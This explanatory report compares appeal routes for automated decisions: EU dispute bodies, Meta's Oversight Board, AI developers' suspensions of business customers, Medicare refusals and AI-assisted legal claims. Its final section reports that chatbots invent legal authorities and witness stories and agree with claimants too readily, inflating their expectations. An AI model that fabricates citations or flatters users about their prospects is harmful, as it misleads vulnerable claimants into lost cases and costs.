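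The Commission's 2020 draft followed this model, but the final Act did not. Legislators made the decisions non-binding, partly because critics feared that a binding system would privatise the courts. They also reduced the user's fee to an optional, nominal one. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, describe how even that fee disappeared because users choose the body and go to one that doesn't charge. The Irish centre announced a fee of €5 and never collected it, the Italian body dropped its €10 fee, and Hungary's regulator cut a similar one to zero in March 2026. Sullivan and colleagues conclude that the system now rewards quantity over quality. They write from the platforms' side, drawing on their experience with the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, an industry group that runs a working group of platforms on Article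 21.

Their worry is reasonable. A user loses nothing by submitting a weak case, and a body that often sided with platforms might lose users to its rivals, much as American arbitrators lose work by displeasing brokerage firms. But the centre upheld the platform in 41% of the cases it examined and rejected nearly half of all disputes as ineligible, which a body that only wanted to please users wouldn't do. The Act also limits what a body can charge a platform to the body's actual costs, as the law firm Freshfields' *DSA decoded #8* explains.

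The effect on platforms is probably worse. Suppose a body charges the platform €100 a case, and finding the suspended user's content costs the platform another €20. The platform owes the €100 whether it wins or loses, so spending the €20 only improves its chance of winning a case whose outcome it could ignore if it lost. Under the rules of the experiment, it would pay the €100 only if it lost. If sending the content raised its chance of winning from zero to 65%, spending €20 would save it an average of €65 in fees.

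Even if the old model refunded the fee to winners, it would still burden users. Someone with a 35% chance of winning would lose €6.50 on average from a €10 fee, and people who need their account for work may be least able to judge their chances.

Under the current rules, platforms have more to fear from regulators than from dispute settlement bodies. In 2025 the German regulator received 2,033 complaints under the Act, opened 26 proceedings and imposed no fines, according to PPC Land. The European Commission supervises the largest platforms and could do more. The *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, an outside report the Commission published in November 2026, concludes that the system works but depends on good-faith cooperation. It does not assess whether the largest platforms are breaking the law.

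### What the platforms reply

Platforms often argue that a suspension punished behaviour, and that Article 21 covers only decisions about information users have posted. The ODS Network, the settlement bodies' association, gives examples of platforms' refusals on this ground in its *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026). It accepts the argument for behaviour such as phishing or running many accounts to inflate a post's popularity, but rejects it when the behaviour consists of posting, as when several removed posts lead to a ban.

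The creator lost her account over one video, so her dispute should qualify. But if a letter mentioned only "account integrity," the body could not check whether there was a video. The association wants regulators to confirm that a platform must support such a refusal with facts about the case.

Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* (2025) reported that the Irish centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes until August 2025. YouTube cited privacy, telling Courthouse News that the centre lacked the safeguards needed to receive users' data and that YouTube would share nothing without an agreement that complied with EU data protection law. The concern is serious because a comment thread includes posts by people who never agreed to an outside review. The bodies answer that the duty to cooperate gives platforms a legal basis for sharing what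 a case requires. YouTube and the centre have since signed a data-sharing agreement and YouTube has begun sending content, so they could evidently remove the obstacle. YouTube still maintains that comments fall outside the Act.

Thomas Hughes, the centre's chief executive, told Courthouse News for *Big Tech’s moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe’s appeals system* (2026) that platforms often blame "operational limitations" for not sending evidence about suspensions. This is partly believable, since Eder and colleagues note that some platforms struggle to trace their own moderation decisions from start to finish. But a platform that can't find the post it banned a user for can't give that user a good internal appeal either.

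### Can individual appeals correct a system?

Evelyn Douek argued in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) that most of the improvement in moderation has to come from outside appeals. She pointed out that platforms make the important choices before any individual case, when they write rules, set how sensitive the detection software should be and decide which languages get enough reviewers, although lawyers tend to picture moderation as a series of small court cases about one person's speech. Correcting one result doesn't change those choices, and the people who appeal are not a representative sample of those a platform has wronged.

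Suppose the creator's platform removes a million videos a month and 10% of the removals are mistakes. If 5% of the 100,000 wronged users appeal and reviewers catch half of the mistakes, 2,500 people get their videos back. If engineers reduce the error rate to 8%, about 20,000 people never need to appeal. The engineers might do this by making the software more cautious about removing videos, which would leave a larger number of dangerous videos up. Nobody in the creator's appeal would speak for the people those videos might hurt. Douek therefore wanted regulators to examine how platforms run moderation as a whole, including who inside the company can influence decisions and how the company checks the quality of those decisions.

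Hughes argues in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (2026) that reviewing many decisions can expose patterns. When platforms had left up posts reported as hate speech, the centre overturned 70% of the decisions it reviewed. In cases from digiQ, a Slovak association, the figure was 84%. Most of those posts were in Slovak and had either been missed by moderation software or not been assessed. A platform could respond by hiring Slovak-speaking reviewers. The Act also lists carrying out these bodies' decisions as one way the largest platforms can reduce the risks they create.

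Hughes runs one of these bodies and was the founding director of the Oversight Board, so he has reasons to believe in outside review. His evidence shows where to look for failures, but not how common they are. digiQ and two other organisations supplied more than a third of the cases in which the centre saw the content, and they chose which posts to send. Without them, the centre's overturn rate would fall from 59% to about 54%. They are the kind of organised repeat player that Galanter recommended, yet the centre knows of only a handful of their cases in which a platform carried out the decision. The Commission's negotiation over Meta's appeal form, by contrast, will change the procedure for every Facebook and Instagram user in the EU. That supports Douek, although the new form won't help much if nobody reads what users attach to it.

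### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta created the Oversight Board in 2020 to review its decisions on Facebook and Instagram, and funds it through a trust. The Board chooses a few cases and publishes detailed reasons. Meta has promised to carry out the Board's decisions about individual posts unless doing so would break the law. The Board also recommends changes to Meta's policies, which Meta must answer but may reject.

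By the end of 2021, Meta's Oversight Board had received more than a million appeals and published 20 decisions, 14 of them against Meta. A user's chance of a ruling was therefore below 1 in 50,000. The Board first took up a case about a permanently disabled account in January 2026.

The Board makes more sense as a way to change how Meta moderates content. One of its first cases concerned a Brazilian user's post about the symptoms of breast cancer, which Instagram's software had removed because it showed nipples. Meta restored the post once the Board selected the case, but the Board still ruled on it and told Meta to get better at detecting text on images, to help the software recognise health information. Meta did so, and in one 30-day period in 2023, it sent human reviewers about 2,500 posts that its software would previously have removed. One well-chosen appeal therefore helped many people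 besides the user who brought it. But the Board depends on Meta for its money, powers and evidence, and no other large platform has set up anything like it.

### Suing to get an account back

Some Americans have gone to small-claims court instead. Karissa Bell (2024), in Engadget's *How small claims court became Meta's customer service hotline*, interviewed five people in four states who had sued Meta over lost accounts. Three recovered at least one account. One of the five won damages and another got a cash settlement, while courts dismissed two of the cases. People who sued successfully were probably more willing to talk to a reporter, so the real success rate may be lower.

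Suing Meta in small-claims court gets a user's complaint to someone who can act on it. The user might pay $75 to file, while Meta might spend $1,500 to send someone to the hearing. Restoring an account costs Meta very little, so a lawyer who sees that the user has a point will want to settle. In many states, a small-claims judge can award money but can't order a company to reopen an account. Users who sued therefore still needed Meta's agreement, but the lawsuit gave Meta a reason to negotiate that its appeal form had not.

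Hacking victims can gain the most from this because Article 21 mostly excludes them. The Irish centre does not take disputes about hacked accounts, and Hungary's body has rejected disputes over suspensions that followed a hack because it found no separate moderation decision to review.

The creator would have a harder case because American law protects platforms from many claims over what they remove, and the platform can argue that she agreed to its rules. In court, however, the platform would have to identify the video at issue.

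## What can small businesses do when a model developer cuts them off?

Losing an account can also close a business that builds its product on someone else's AI model. Suppose three people run a service that answers appointment messages for 40 dental practices. Each practice pays $300 a month, for a total of $12,000, and the firm spends $2,000 of that on a model from a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Its software sends each patient's message to the developer through an API, a connection that lets one program use another, and passes the model's answer back. If the developer closes the account, the answers stop at once.

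The developer can also hurt the firm without closing its account, by raising prices, retiring the model that the firm spent months testing, or changing its rules. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), customers may not use the company's models in a service that under-18s are likely to use. The dental firm could break that rule by taking on an orthodontist as a customer, because many orthodontic patients are teenagers.

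The firm also depends on its users' behavior. Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on how much rule-breaking it sees across their whole account, so abusive messages from one practice's patients could count against the other 39 practices.

### What the contracts allow

Small customers usually accept the developer's standard contract with a click. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* with the May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement. According to a summary by ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, OpenAI's current version took effect on January 1, 2026, and has the same cap on liability and similar grounds for suspension.

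| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| When can the developer suspend a customer? | It reasonably believes that the customer or a user broke the rules, that there is a security risk, or that serving the customer is illegal or would cost materially more | The law requires it, the customer broke the rules, or there is a security emergency |
| Does the customer get notice of a suspension? | Anthropic makes reasonable efforts | OpenAI makes reasonable efforts, unless it has to act first |
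| Can the developer end the contract if nobody broke it? | Yes, with 30 days' notice | Normally not before the agreed term ends |
| How soon can prices change? | 30 days after posting at the latest | 14 days after posting |
| How much can the developer owe? | A year's fees, and no lost profits | The same, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Where do disputes go? | 45 days of talks, then arbitration | 60 days of talks, then arbitration, or a small-claims court |

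Anthropic may suspend a customer it reasonably believes has broken the rules, and it accepts no liability for the consequences. A reasonable mistake is therefore not a breach of contract. The dental firm would have to argue that Anthropic's belief was unreasonable, but only Anthropic knows what its detector flagged. OpenAI's agreement, by contrast, allowed a suspension if the customer had actually broken the rules, so a mistake was more likely to be a breach. Google can stop serving a customer while it is still investigating, according to ConductAtlas.

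Even a firm that proved a breach would recover little. Suppose the cut-off lasts ten days and ten practices leave that would have stayed another two years. The firm loses $72,000 in revenue. It can't claim lost profits from either developer, and its other claims are capped at $24,000, its fees for a year. It may have no other losses, since it pays by usage and used nothing while locked out.

Anthropic's terms also require 45 days of talks before arbitration, which takes place in San Francisco, or in Dublin for customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Customers can still ask a court for an urgent order to restore access, but a lawyer could easily charge more for that than the firm pays Anthropic in a year. Under another clause, neither side counts as the drafter, which is meant to stop the firm from relying on a common rule that judges read unclear terms against whoever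 wrote them.

A third party's lawsuit could cost the firm much more. Each side promises to indemnify the other (cover its costs if someone else sues). Anthropic will defend a paying customer against claims that the model's answers infringe copyright, and OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) give API customers similar protection. But Anthropic's promise excludes claims that arise from combining its model with other technology, which is most of what a deployer does. In return, the dental firm must defend Anthropic against claims about anything its users type in. The cap of a year's fees applies to neither promise, so the firm could owe Anthropic far more than Anthropic could owe it for a wrongful suspension.

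Larger customers can do better because they sign a negotiated order. Under OpenAI's agreement, an order form overrides the standard terms wherever the two conflict, and most later changes to those terms don't affect a form that both sides have signed. Orders placed through an automated web page aren't protected from later changes in this way. A bank that spends $5 million a year can therefore fix its price, ask for longer notice and hold OpenAI to both. The dental firm could ask for the same, but OpenAI has little reason to pay lawyers to redraft a contract worth $24,000 a year. A big order also has risks, since a customer that promised a minimum spend generally owes the rest if the contract ends early.

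Developers have good reasons for some of these terms. A developer that spots a customer using its model for a cyberattack has to act within minutes and can't hear the customer's side first. It also doesn't know how much each customer would lose, whereas the dental firm knows its own likely losses and can prepare for them. If developers had to pay for lost business, they would raise prices for everyone, and customers would have less reason to keep a backup.

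Compensation might not cost much, though. Suppose a developer wrongly suspends one small customer in 200 each year, and each of them loses $72,000. Paying them in full would cost an average of $360 a year across all small customers, or 1.5% of the dental firm's annual bill. A developer that had to pay for its mistakes would also try harder to avoid them.

### Bans and appeals at Anthropic

Anthropic has published its ban and appeal totals for each half-year since July 2024.

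| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of bans appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Bans overturned per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 14 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 14 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 12 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 37 |

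Anthropic overturned 1,500 bans in the second half of 2024, and the number it overturned per 10,000 bans barely changed through the end of 2025. In the first half of 2026, it banned about eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months and overturned about 25 times as many bans, so the rate roughly tripled.

These figures only loosely limit the possible number of wrongful bans. If reviewers decided every appeal correctly and everyone who didn't appeal deserved the ban, Anthropic wrongly banned 42,000 accounts in the first half of 2026. If the people who didn't appeal were innocent as often as those who did, it wrongly banned 1.2 million. The true number is probably closer to 42,000, because spammers who open accounts in bulk have little reason to appeal, but it could be higher if reviewers often reject good appeals.

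The totals also do not separate businesses from individuals. When Anthropic suspended about 70 users at alpinisme's agricultural technology firm, each employee received an email with a link to a personal appeal. That decision may have added 70 bans and one appeal to the totals. Anthropic also does not publish how long appeals take, and even a successful one may come after a business has lost its customers.

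OpenAI has made similar mistakes. It said in a status notice that a fault had caused it to suspend some accounts incorrectly and that it had restored them, but it did not say how many. In November 2026, users reported closures that included shared team accounts, although the reports were unverified, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts*. When a developer finds a faulty detector and restores every account the detector caught, it helps people who would never have appealed. Ban totals from other developers would be hard to compare with Anthropic's because a company that attracts more spam accounts will ban more people without necessarily making more mistakes.

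### Which complaints worked?

Belo got its accounts back with a brief apology, according to the news site Index.vn. During the 15-hour suspension, its managers had prepared to move the whole company to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Publicity may have helped Belo, because Tom's Hardware reported that other people claimed online to have been filling in the same Google Form for months without result.

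The agricultural firm had less success a few days later. Its staff privately messaged an Anthropic employee who had replied in Belo's thread on X, but got no answer. The firm's API account, which it paid for separately, kept working, and the firm received a renewal bill. But its administrators could not see usage or billing because Anthropic had banned their email addresses. Index.vn covered what seems to be the same case, though it reported 110 suspended employees.

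Anthropic's help page now has a "Request a review" button for members of a suspended organisation, which suits a firm better than 70 separate appeals. But Anthropic warns there that replies are taking longer than normal.

Peter Steinberger lost a dispute with Anthropic in April 2026, after it stopped letting people use their Claude subscriptions to run outside tools such as his OpenClaw, so users had to pay extra. He and a colleague had tried to talk Anthropic out of the change, according to heise online's *Anthropic is removing OpenClaw from its Claude subscriptions*. dev.ua's *Anthropic temporarily bans OpenClaw creator from accessing Claude* recounts that Anthropic suspended his account soon afterwards for "suspicious" activity. He recovered it within hours by complaining in public.

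Restoring one account cost Anthropic almost nothing, but reversing the price change would have been expensive. An Anthropic employee explained in Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) that such tools can run for hours and the subscriptions were not priced for that. Publicity seems to work best against mistakes that are cheap to fix.

An appeal is also unlikely to help if the reviewer applies the same rule that led to the ban. In October 2026, Claude users complained that Anthropic had blocked them after they verified their identity with Russian documents (Meduza, *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification showed a Russian passport*, 2026). Anthropic bans accounts from unsupported countries. If a passport is enough to trigger that rule, a Russian working for a firm in Berlin could lose access, and a reviewer who applied the rule correctly would uphold the ban.

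Disputes over small sums can also go unresolved. In p.pa's *How OpenAI lost a paying customer over $160 it refuses to explain* (2026), a lighting designer describes losing 491.8 Codex credits within one second on July 9. The designer bought 1,000 more for $48.40 that never appeared, and OpenAI's support confirmed in writing that the balance was still zero. By August the designer had given up on support and posted the story on OpenAI's forum. The designer could still try a small-claims court, as some of Meta's users did.

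### When the developer has its own reasons

Windsurf, a popular coding tool, was far larger than the dental firm and still lost most of its supply. In June 2025, Anthropic gave it less than a week's notice before cutting off nearly all of its direct capacity for the Claude 3 models, even though Windsurf was willing to pay, according to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025). Windsurf removed direct access to those models for free users and offered a discount on Google's Gemini while it looked for Claude capacity elsewhere.

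OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and also blamed limited computing capacity, according to The Decoder (2025). The sale fell through, and the AI company Cognition agreed to buy Windsurf in mid-July. Within days, Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. Cognition did not explain why, but Anthropic no longer risked supplying OpenAI.

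A notice period might not have protected Windsurf. Anthropic's current standard terms require 30 days' notice to end a contract when neither side has broken it, but a developer could cut a customer's capacity to almost nothing and argue that the contract was still in force.

A shortage of computing power may affect smaller customers too, but there is little evidence that it caused Anthropic to ban corporate accounts. Gergely suggested in May 2026 in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that it might have been part of the reason. Anthropic did have a shortage, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just said that the company planned for tenfold growth and saw about eightyfold. However, Anthropic called Belo's suspension a false positive, and closing 60 office accounts would have saved very little computing power.

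Sometimes a government order forces a developer to cut customers off. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from letting any foreign national use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, so the company switched the models off for everyone, according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that technology and cybersecurity customers were frustrated.

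An appeal to Anthropic would have been useless, and its terms exclude liability when the law forces a suspension. But Anthropic was also losing business, so it had a strong reason to press the government. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company restored access to Fable 5 on July 1. Small customers benefited from Anthropic's negotiation with the government without taking part in it.

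### Paying for a way out

Since the dental firm can expect little compensation and an unpredictable review, its best protection may be a second supplier. If *p* is the yearly chance of a cut-off, *L* the loss that a backup would prevent and *B* the yearly cost of keeping the backup ready, the backup pays for itself when

*p* × *L* > *B*

Suppose the firm spends $200 a month, or $2,400 a year, testing its service on another developer's model, and being able to switch quickly would prevent $60,000 of the $72,000 loss from a cut-off. The backup is worth its cost if the chance of a cut-off is above 4% a year. If the chance is 1%, the firm would save money on average by going without one, although it may still want one if a $72,000 loss would bankrupt it. A firm ten times as large might pay about the same for testing and have ten times as much to lose, so its threshold would be 0.4%. Backups are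 therefore another protection that costs large firms relatively less.

Belo's Molina also concluded that companies need more than one AI provider, but warned that switching is not straightforward. A different model may answer the same instructions differently, and the firm may lose stored conversations. The firm can more easily keep its own copies of instructions and records, and use a separate email address to administer each service. Separate addresses might have spared the agricultural firm its billing problem.

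The firm could also buy the same model through a cloud company, as Windsurf did for part of its supply. This protects the firm from a mistaken ban but not from a government order. A model that the firm downloads and runs itself is the most secure option, because no developer can switch it off remotely. But the firm then has to run the equipment, and the model may be less capable.

### Does EU law help?

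European law gives the dental firm less help than it gives the cooking creator. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), only some features of its Claude.ai app fall under the Act, so a firm that uses the model through an API probably can't use the Act's internal appeals or out-of-court dispute bodies.

The EU's platform-to-business regulation, which has applied since July 2020, sounds more promising. A platform that suspends a business must give it a statement of reasons, including the specific facts, by the time the suspension takes effect. If the platform closes the account permanently, it must normally give 30 days' notice. All but small platforms must also offer a free internal complaints system and name mediators. Anthropic notified Belo that it had been suspended but provided none of these other protections.

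However, the regulation covers search engines and intermediaries, such as online marketplaces and app stores, through which businesses reach consumers. A developer that sells access to a model is a supplier, and the dental practices don't find the firm through the developer's website. The regulation might protect a business that offers an app to consumers through a store the developer runs, but only in disputes about its place in the store.

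In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation as part of a plan to simplify digital law, arguing that newer laws already covered much of what it did. Most customers of model developers would lose little from repeal, because the regulation hardly applies to them. But repeal would remove rules that lawmakers could otherwise extend to model developers.

Under the EU's Data Act, an unfair contract term that one business imposes on another is not binding. This rule has applied to new contracts since September 2025. A term that excludes liability for gross negligence is always unfair, and one that lets the stronger company end the contract at unreasonably short notice is presumed unfair unless there are serious grounds for it. In judging the notice, a court must consider whether the customer could switch to a comparable service and how much money it would lose.

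This rule would only partly help the dental firm because it covers only terms about access to data, its use, and related duties. The firm could use it to challenge a clause that kept it from retrieving its stored conversations, but would have a much weaker case against a clause that let the developer stop answering new messages. The firm would also need to have tried and failed to negotiate the term, so simply clicking "I agree" might not qualify. An email asking for a longer notice period could later help the firm show that it had tried.

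The EU's AI Act requires model developers to give information to businesses that build on their models, but not to keep supplying them. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to give these businesses documentation about what the model can do and where it fails. For uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, a company that supplies a component must also agree in writing with the product's maker on the information and technical access the maker needs to comply. A maker of recruitment software might use that agreement to bargain for notice before a cut-off. The requirement for a written agreement doesn't cover software for booking dental appointments, which isn't high-risk.

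A European firm could also complain to a competition authority that the developer had abused a dominant position. That would be hard to prove while customers can switch between models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, even if this particular customer loses ten dental practices by switching.

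## Why do so few people appeal, and does AI assistance change that?

The dental firm would notice a cut-off within minutes and know which developer to blame. But many people with a good complaint about an AI system don't know that anything went wrong, so they never get to choose between a formal and an informal appeal. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) divides the path to a dispute into three steps: naming, blaming and claiming.

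### Where complaints disappear

Naming means realising that an experience has harmed you. Shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation once took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became a basis for compensation only when they came to see their breathing as a problem. Blaming means holding someone responsible, such as the employer or the insulation's manufacturer, and thinking that something could be done. Claiming means telling that company and asking for a remedy. If the company refuses, or delays so long that the worker takes it as a refusal, the two sides have a dispute.

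Most complaints end early, according to Felstiner and colleagues, because people don't see what happened as a harm or because they grumble to friends but never to the company. Reformers have mostly worked on the last step, with fee waivers, small-claims courts and legal aid. Felstiner and colleagues suspected that such help goes mainly to people who have already got through the earlier steps. If those people also tend to be better off, the reforms could widen the inequality they are meant to reduce.

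Suppose an employer's screening software wrongly rejects 1,000 job applicants. Of these, 100 suspect that something went wrong, 50 blame the employer and 10 complain. If a charity offered a free lawyer to everyone who blamed the employer, at most 50 people would complain. If the employer instead had to show applicants how the software had scored them, and 600 realised that something had gone wrong, 60 would complain without lawyers, assuming the same proportions went on to blame the employer and complain.

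AI systems make naming and blaming harder. A rejected applicant gets the same email whether a person or a program read her application. Even if she knows about the software, she can't tell whether it marks women down without comparing her result with other people's. If a platform quietly shows a cook's videos to fewer people, she sees only her falling view counts and may conclude that her recipes have got worse. Unless the platform gives a reason, she can't tell whether its decision was a mistake.

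Some losses are also too small to investigate. If a pricing system overcharges each user by $2 a month, most will never check the bill.

### Refused treatment in Medicare Advantage

People should find it easier to notice when an insurer refuses to cover a treatment, because their own doctor asked for it, but few appeal even then. The best figures come from Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Almost all members need their insurer's approval before it will pay for some kinds of care, such as a hospital stay or chemotherapy.

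Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Only 11.5% of the refusals led to an appeal. The insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals they reconsidered.

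Out of every 1,000 refusals, then, 115 led to an appeal and the insurers reversed about 93. The other 885 stood because nobody appealed. If those 885 were wrong as often as the ones people appealed, about 714 patients went without care that their insurer would have approved on a second look. That estimate is probably too high, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But even if only one in five of the 885 was wrong, the insurers left 177 wrong refusals in place, almost twice as many as they corrected. Appeals correct more mistakes than they miss only if fewer than about one in ten of the unappealed refusals were wrong.

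A reversal does not always mean the denial was a mistake. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment. Some patients who didn't appeal may also have got what they needed through a new request or a different treatment.

The share of refusals that people appealed ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser, which generally runs its own hospitals, to 19.9% at CVS. Centene reversed 95.5% of the refusals that people appealed. By comparison, people appeal about 3.5% of Anthropic's bans, and about a tenth of those appeals succeed.

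Such good odds ought to attract more appeals, but many patients probably don't know them, and some may be too ill to deal with the paperwork. Others may take the refusal as a medical judgement that they don't need the treatment, in which case they have not got past naming. Most of the dismissed workers in Mexico City, by contrast, greatly overestimated their chances.

It is unclear how many of these refusals involved an algorithm, because insurers report to Medicare the number of requests, refusals and appeals, but not how they reached each decision. KFF mentions that insurers' use of AI to review requests may contribute to delays and to refusals of necessary care. Bad software could explain the high reversal rate, but so could hurried human reviewers or missing forms. In January 2026 the government began its own test of AI review for selected services under traditional Medicare in six states.

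### Are more people making claims?

A chatbot can help with all three steps. Someone can describe a bad experience and learn whether it may be unlawful, who is responsible and how to complain. Adam Hatcher, the president of Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, tried this by telling ChatGPT he had been dismissed. Within ten minutes he had an application ready to file, a witness statement containing a largely invented story, and an estimate that he could expect $15,000 to $40,000, according to Dynamic Business.

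Hatcher still thinks chatbots have improved access to justice in one respect. A dismissed worker has only 21 days to apply to the Commission and may never have heard of it. In Information Age's *AI floods Fair Work claims*, he calls it "a win" that such a worker can learn within minutes that it exists and how to apply. He also warns that the same tools can give hopeless cases a "sheen of legal plausibility".

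By the end of April 2026, the Fair Work Commission had received 44,039 claims that financial year, almost as many as in the whole of the previous one (The Nightly, *AI-fuelled surge in unfair dismissal, other claims*, 2026). Unfair dismissal claims have risen by 41% and one other category of dispute by 135% (QLS Proctor, *Fair Work Commission president reveals perfect storm as AI funding cuts hit*, 2026).

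Hatcher attributes the growth mainly to AI. Consultants working for the Commission surveyed 408 applicants and found that about 40% had used AI. *Fair Work Commission responds to surge in AI-generated claims* (2026), a summary of the research by the Australian law firm Hall & Wilcox, says AI matters most when people are deciding whether to file a claim.

AI probably doesn't explain all of the growth in the Commission's workload. The workload has grown by just over 70% in three years, so about 41% of today's work is new. If only 40% of applicants used AI, it could explain all of that growth only if almost none of them would have applied without it. However, applicants may under-report their AI use, since Commission members thought they saw it in 50% to 75% of cases. Longer filings also add work without adding claims.

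US federal courts show a similar increase. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) reports that civil cases in which at least one side had no lawyer, excluding those brought by prisoners, rose from about 23,200 a year between 2005 and 2022 (about 11% of the total) to 41,490 in 2025 (16.8%). The growth came from plaintiffs, while the number of defendants without lawyers fell slightly. It was largest in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where writing the complaint is much of the work, and almost absent in areas such as patents. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports 29,323 cases in 2026 as of May.

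Shah and Levy also ran 1,600 complaints through software that detects AI-generated text. It flagged one of the 800 filed before 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. They don't claim to prove that AI caused the increase, because everyone got access to it at the same time, leaving no group without it for comparison.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that economic hardship could explain the increase just as well as AI. Households have fallen behind on their debts, and federal agencies have dropped cases they used to bring for people. Self-represented filings also rose by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, long before chatbots, according to MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. Hardship probably contributed, but people who fall behind on their debts usually get sued, and the recent growth came from plaintiffs. The agencies'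 withdrawal explains that growth better, but it came mostly in 2025, and the share of self-represented cases had already risen to 14.5% in 2024. The response also questions the detection software because nobody had benchmarked it on legal text. One false alarm in 800 older complaints is fairly good evidence that the software rarely flags human writing, but it doesn't show how often the software misses AI writing.

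Medicare appeals did not show the same pattern, at least at first. The share of refusals that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.7% in 2023, then slipped to 11.5% in 2024, when chatbots were already popular.

### Do the new claimants win?

Self-represented plaintiffs in federal court lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to a study cited in ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. Shah and Levy compared the outcomes of self-represented cases before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, counting only cases that ended within 180 days.

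| How the case ended | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed it | about 60% | 63% |
| Settled | about 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented side lost a judgment | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented side won a judgment | under 1% | under 1% |

The chances barely changed, but the number of cases doubled. Settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900 by mid-2025. If AI brought in even a fraction of the extra cases, some people received money who would otherwise have received nothing, although the court data do not show how much. The table shows little sign that easier filing brought in weaker cases.

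Complaints that look AI-written seem to do worse than others. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined 12,842 complaints by people without lawyers and flagged those with even sentence lengths, varied vocabulary and words that chatbots overuse. Among recent complaints written without a court form, judges dismissed 61.1% of those flagged and 53.6% of the others. The flagged complaints cited more law, with a median of 6.0 citations per thousand words compared with 4.4 for the others. Their win rate was slightly lower, but too few cases reached a judgment for the difference to mean much.

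This doesn't show that AI makes a case worse. A person with a weak claim may have turned to a chatbot because they couldn't find a lawyer, or may not have filed at all without its help. About 79% of the flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared in the data before, compared with 70% of the others, so many of them may be newcomers. The method also misses anyone who carefully edited the chatbot's prose.

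Cohen-Sasson's figures on fee waivers, which courts grant to people who can't afford to file, support part of what Felstiner and colleagues feared. Poorer people are filing more, but filing has grown faster among better-off people. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Because the total number of these plaintiffs grew, that works out at roughly 1,760 people with waivers a quarter before ChatGPT and 2,310 after, an increase of about 31%. The number without waivers grew by about 72%.

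Two Australian cases from August 2026 show what a chatbot can and can't do for a claimant. A casual academic named Baker used AI to prepare his case against Macquarie University and won recognition as a part-time employee. The law was fairly conventional, and AI probably helped mainly by showing him that he had a case, as Dynamic Business' *AI helped a worker win a landmark case* argues. In the other case, Aldi dismissed Sadnan Khan three days before he reached the six months' service he needed for his claim, and his AI-drafted submissions used the wrong date. The Commission raised the problem within two days of his application and later told him that he would very probably lose, but he carried on and had to pay $1,230 towards Aldi's costs.

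Khan had free, accurate advice from the tribunal but preferred the chatbot's. The Commission's researchers heard that chatbots often agree with applicants too readily, which inflates their expectations. This also makes settlement harder, because a worker who thinks her $5,000 claim is worth $40,000 will turn down a good offer.

Chatbots also invent legal authorities. In October 2025 Ireland's Workplace Relations Commission called the use of fabricated authorities in a claim against Ryanair an "abuse of process", according to the barristers' chambers 3PB. Britain's employment tribunals issued guidance in June 2026 warning that they would treat such citations as a serious matter. Since October 20, 2026, anyone who uses AI to prepare a document for Australia's Fair Work Commission has had to say so and check the contents personally. The Commission can give less weight to documents that break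 the rules, order the person to pay costs or dismiss the case. A company's lawyer will spot a false citation quickly, but a claimant without a legal database may have no easy way to check one.

### Longer queues

In US federal courts, self-represented cases still end about as quickly as they did before ChatGPT, but they create more work. Shah and Levy counted the filings, orders and other entries in each case's first 180 days. By mid-2025 the average self-represented case had 23.3 entries, up from 16.9, and total entries per court had risen by 158%.

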